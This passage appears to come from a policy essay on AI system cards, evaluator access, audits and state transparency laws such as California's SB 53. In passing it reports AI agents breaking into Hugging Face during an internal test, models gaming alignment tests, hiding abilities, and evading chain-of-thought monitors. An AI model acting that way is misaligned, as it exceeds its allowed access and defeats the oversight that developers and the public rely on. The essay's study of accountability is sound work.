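Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which would at least tell readers how much an evaluator had been able to see.

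| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | See some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A release with much greater capabilities |
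| AL3 | See all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the test results |

Further training can bring out abilities in a model that ordinary prompts do not. An evaluator who knows how the company ran its own tests can also look for what the company overlooked.

Companies have reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access to their models. An evaluator can sometimes estimate a model's size from the probabilities it returns, and one who works for several companies could carry know-how between them. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can let evaluators study a model's internals through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. Other industries already use non-disclosure agreements, temporary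 accounts and supervised reading rooms to protect confidential information.

Time is harder to provide. The longest evaluations they describe last more than 20 working days, or about four weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and published the GPT-6.2 card 75 days later, so an evaluation of that length would take up more than a third of the interval. Evaluators could start while the company is still working on the model, but then they would be testing a version that might change before release. A company that wants a thorough check of the final version has to wait for it.

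### More evidence or formal audits

Even with better access, evaluators still need to know what to check. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in summer 2026, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

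Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. There is no settled way to measure how risky a model is, so an auditor who signs off on a claim that the risk is "low" is mostly giving an opinion. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to first produce much more concrete evidence, and to publish as much of it as they can.

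She expects publication to help researchers at AI companies, who already read rivals' cards for ideas but rarely find enough detail to copy a safety method and see whether it works for them. Outside scientists, who gain less from moving fast, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one without being noticed. METR partly followed this approach in its Hugging Face report, publishing an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

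The argument for formal audits is that a company might conceal or manipulate its evidence. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Asking such a company to publish more does little if it still chooses what to publish. An auditor with a right to see internal records is more likely to find what is missing, and can also examine biological results that would be dangerous to publish.

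Some proposals would make the audits easier to judge. A standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to answer the question at hand. A proposal for "audit cards" would have evaluators report the computing power and data they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work.

Cotra's objection is much stronger against audits of a company's overall conclusion about risk than against audits of its test results. Even without a science of loss of control, an auditor could already compare the published scores with the test logs, confirm that the company tested the version it released, and count the runs it left out. The auditor would only have to state clearly which claims the audit covered, so that readers didn't assume a model was safe because its published scores were accurate.

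### What former employees add

Employees can see drafts and test records that no reader or visiting evaluator sees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Kokotajlo was talking about research, but if he was right, the same pressure could affect system cards.

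David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches before he resigned. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wants AI companies to adopt safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation.

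Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He adds that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

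OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He said it was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

None of the passages that news outlets quoted accuses OpenAI of publishing false results. Robinson also speaks well of the people he worked with, writing that they "try to make good choices" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). His resignation is therefore poor evidence that anyone falsified a card.

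Robinson's complaint is better evidence against the conclusions in the cards. He calls the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse", and few people know better how OpenAI used such measures. Haste also makes honest mistakes more likely, though nothing links his complaint to any particular error, such as the health scores that OpenAI corrected 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

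华尔街见闻 reports that another former insider, Joshua Achiam, who spent almost nine years at OpenAI, agreed with the main criticism. He called Robinson sober and careful, and said that safety practices good enough a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Robinson thinks that new rules and laws will not be enough unless the culture inside the companies changes too. But he wrote that he and his colleagues had been too busy to consider big changes, and that much of the incentive for safety would have to come "from outside the company".

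## Whether the law should require system cards

Part of the outside incentive that Robinson asked for already exists. California has required the largest AI developers to publish the core of a system card since January 2026, New York and Illinois will follow, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws matter more for companies that publish late or not at all than for OpenAI, which already publishes far more than the American laws require.

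### What California requires

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and government could check it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill that followed "very light-touch". Lawmakers had dropped a requirement for outside audits from it in response to opposition.

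The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

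SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore covers the newer material in system cards, but it does not require results broken down by group, which Mitchell wanted, or figures on energy use.

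The deadline would have settled several disputes in 2025. If Grok 4 was above the computing threshold, xAI's six-week delay would have broken the law. Google could not have relied on calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview, because making a model available for others to use counts as deploying it. OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would also have failed if its training had exceeded the threshold, regardless of how it compared with rival models.

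Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train their models, so outsiders often cannot tell which models SB 53 covers. The law directs a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to favour definitions that outsiders can verify.

A company may redact its report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Only large developers face penalties, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of these developers.

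### New York, Illinois and Europe

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. Both states copied most of California's definitions, the contents of the transparency report and the grounds for redaction. The main differences are in timing, audits and penalties.

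| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

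The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office that can consider further publication requirements, so New York could ask for fuller cards without passing another law. The act also requires companies to describe their safety frameworks "in detail", a phrase that California's law omits.

Dunne (2026) notes that Illinois is the only American jurisdiction to require an independent audit of a developer's safety practices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows the auditor to read unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to do so on its premises and without taking notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

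The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* objects that, without a trusted framework for evaluation, such audits would be inconsistent or even meaningless. In Illinois, auditors only have to judge whether the company substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The lack of a trusted evaluation framework would be a serious problem if they had to certify that a model was safe. The Illinois audit is much closer to the narrow kind that withstands Cotra's objection, though the auditor would still have little to check if the company's framework were vague.

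The European Union's AI Act relies more on confidential reports. Its strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As passed in 2024, the Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

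The American laws also keep some reports from the public. Large developers must send each state, normally every three months, a summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries and the reports of safety incidents are exempt from public records laws. The public will get only yearly overviews of the incidents, with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

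A company can give officials details that would be dangerous to publish, and it may be more open with them than with its critics. But a confidential report doesn't help a customer choosing between models or a researcher who wants to dispute the company's reasoning.

### Holding OpenAI to its own framework

Under SB 53, large developers set their own safety standards in a framework they write and publish. The law then requires them to follow it. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has used this rule against OpenAI twice.

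The first complaint came in February 2026, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, at that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without those safeguards.

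OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. It said it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

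Clarifying a rule in the system card is too late, because a rule does little to constrain a release if the company can decide what it means in the document announcing that release. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release, which SB 53 would have allowed.

In May, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it calls its official framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the longer framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code. The published document covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For every category except manipulation, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability.

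The second complaint concerned these tiers. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had given no tiers in its cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted these omissions as at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements.

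The omission matters little for cyberattacks, because the description of tier 3 closely resembles the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had openly rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. It matters more for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. At tier 2, a model can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought. The GPT-6 Astra card included individual alignment tests, but OpenAI did not tell readers whether it thought the model had reached that tier.

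It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. It wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory. It never promised to publish a tier in every card. But it also wrote that it currently estimates the risk of loss of control and records its assessments in a "Model Report", its equivalent of California's transparency report. SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of those results. The Midas Project therefore has a reasonable case on loss of control, even if OpenAI did not have to publish a tier. OpenAI could answer that the alignment section of its card is the summary.

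The new document may also make complaints like the one in February harder to bring. OpenAI describes the better-known Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. If a court accepts that only the new document is binding, OpenAI could depart from the Preparedness Framework without violating SB 53, as long as it did not mislead anyone about doing so.

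A company can also change its binding framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the company could release a model under new rules before the public has seen them.

### Would companies say less?

The argument for requiring system cards by law starts with the uneven record of voluntary ones. A common rule would also reduce the disadvantage a company faces when it is more candid than its rivals. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) quotes California's experts as saying that public transparency requirements would "best advance accountability".

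The law also changes what happens when a card is wrong. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Unlike a voluntary commitment, it also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. These employees are often the people who know whether a card matches the test records.

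Companies object that publication could expose trade secrets or help attackers, but SB 53 addresses much of this concern by letting them redact sensitive details. In December 2025, xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data, and argued that complying would force it to give up trade secrets. That argument is much weaker against SB 53, which does not require companies to disclose a model's design or training data. The greater danger is that companies will redact too much, since readers cannot judge a redaction without seeing what was removed.

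Cost is also a weak objection to the current disclosure requirements, because the largest companies already write longer reports and smaller ones have to disclose only basic facts. Deciding whom the law should cover is harder. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of frontier AI would burden developers of fairly harmless models. A threshold for computing power can also miss a dangerous model trained with less. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might require further legislation.

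Critics also warn of a patchwork of state rules. The Center for American Entrepreneurship quotes Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's lead sponsor in the state House, as saying that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best. So far the state rules are fairly similar. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard. More states could join them, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

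The more serious worry is that lawyers will take over the writing and companies will disclose only the minimum. The minimum under SB 53 is low, because the law requires "summaries" but not sample questions, details of elicitation or the score that would have changed the company's conclusion. A few pages might be enough to comply. But the law does not punish a company for reporting bad results, and hiding them could make its statements misleading. OpenAI published its long and often unflattering cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 after SB 53 took effect, so there is little sign yet that the leading companies are cutting their disclosures to the minimum.

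The frameworks are more likely to become vague, because the attorney general can enforce every specific promise in one, while a phrase like "where appropriate" leaves the company room to argue. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. A state that wants clear promises will have to specify some of what a framework must contain, as New York has begun to do by asking for detail.

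### The incident that SB 53 did not clearly cover

Another weakness of SB 53 is that the duty to publish a transparency report begins when a company deploys a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the law gave it no clear duty to tell the public.

It is also doubtful whether OpenAI had to tell the state. A company must report any harm that results from a catastrophic risk, and must report stolen model weights or a loss of control if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injures nobody would have to be reported only if it counted as this kind of deception, and a company could plausibly argue that it didn't.

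Europe has a similar problem. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

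In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. That allegation is about how OpenAI ran its tests, whereas the Midas Project's complaints are mainly about whether OpenAI followed and reported on its own framework.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a year after lobbying against the bill. It wanted the law to make companies monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that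 early-stage companies often could not absorb the costs of compliance. Kimura thinks the rules may favour OpenAI and still be necessary. Lawmakers could limit that advantage by applying the rules only to companies above the existing revenue threshold.

OpenAI's proposal would make development safer, but the public might not learn more as a result. To inform the public, California would have to require companies to publish an account of serious incidents in testing, perhaps after a delay that gave them time to fix the flaws.

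In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which gives advice on carrying out SB 53. It calls the law a "critical first step" and says California should build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It adds that the state still has to work out how detailed frameworks should be, the problem behind both of the Midas Project's complaints. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these decisions. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser is at OpenAI.

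### Federal proposals

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states are increasingly regulating AI, although President Trump has warned them not to. Federal policymakers have begun to consider national rules too. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act.

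*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes one of the more demanding proposals. Companies would publish frameworks that meet federal standards, and government examiners would check the companies' work with help from accredited private verifiers. In the final phase, the government would assign the verifiers so that a company could not choose a lenient one. Companies would also file quarterly reports on how far AI was automating their research. The public would not see the confidential filings, but the government would publish a combined report each year.

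Such a system would do more than SB 53 to establish whether companies' claims are true, but much of the evidence would stay with the government. Congress could create a federal duty to publish system cards, or it could remove the existing duty under California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it.
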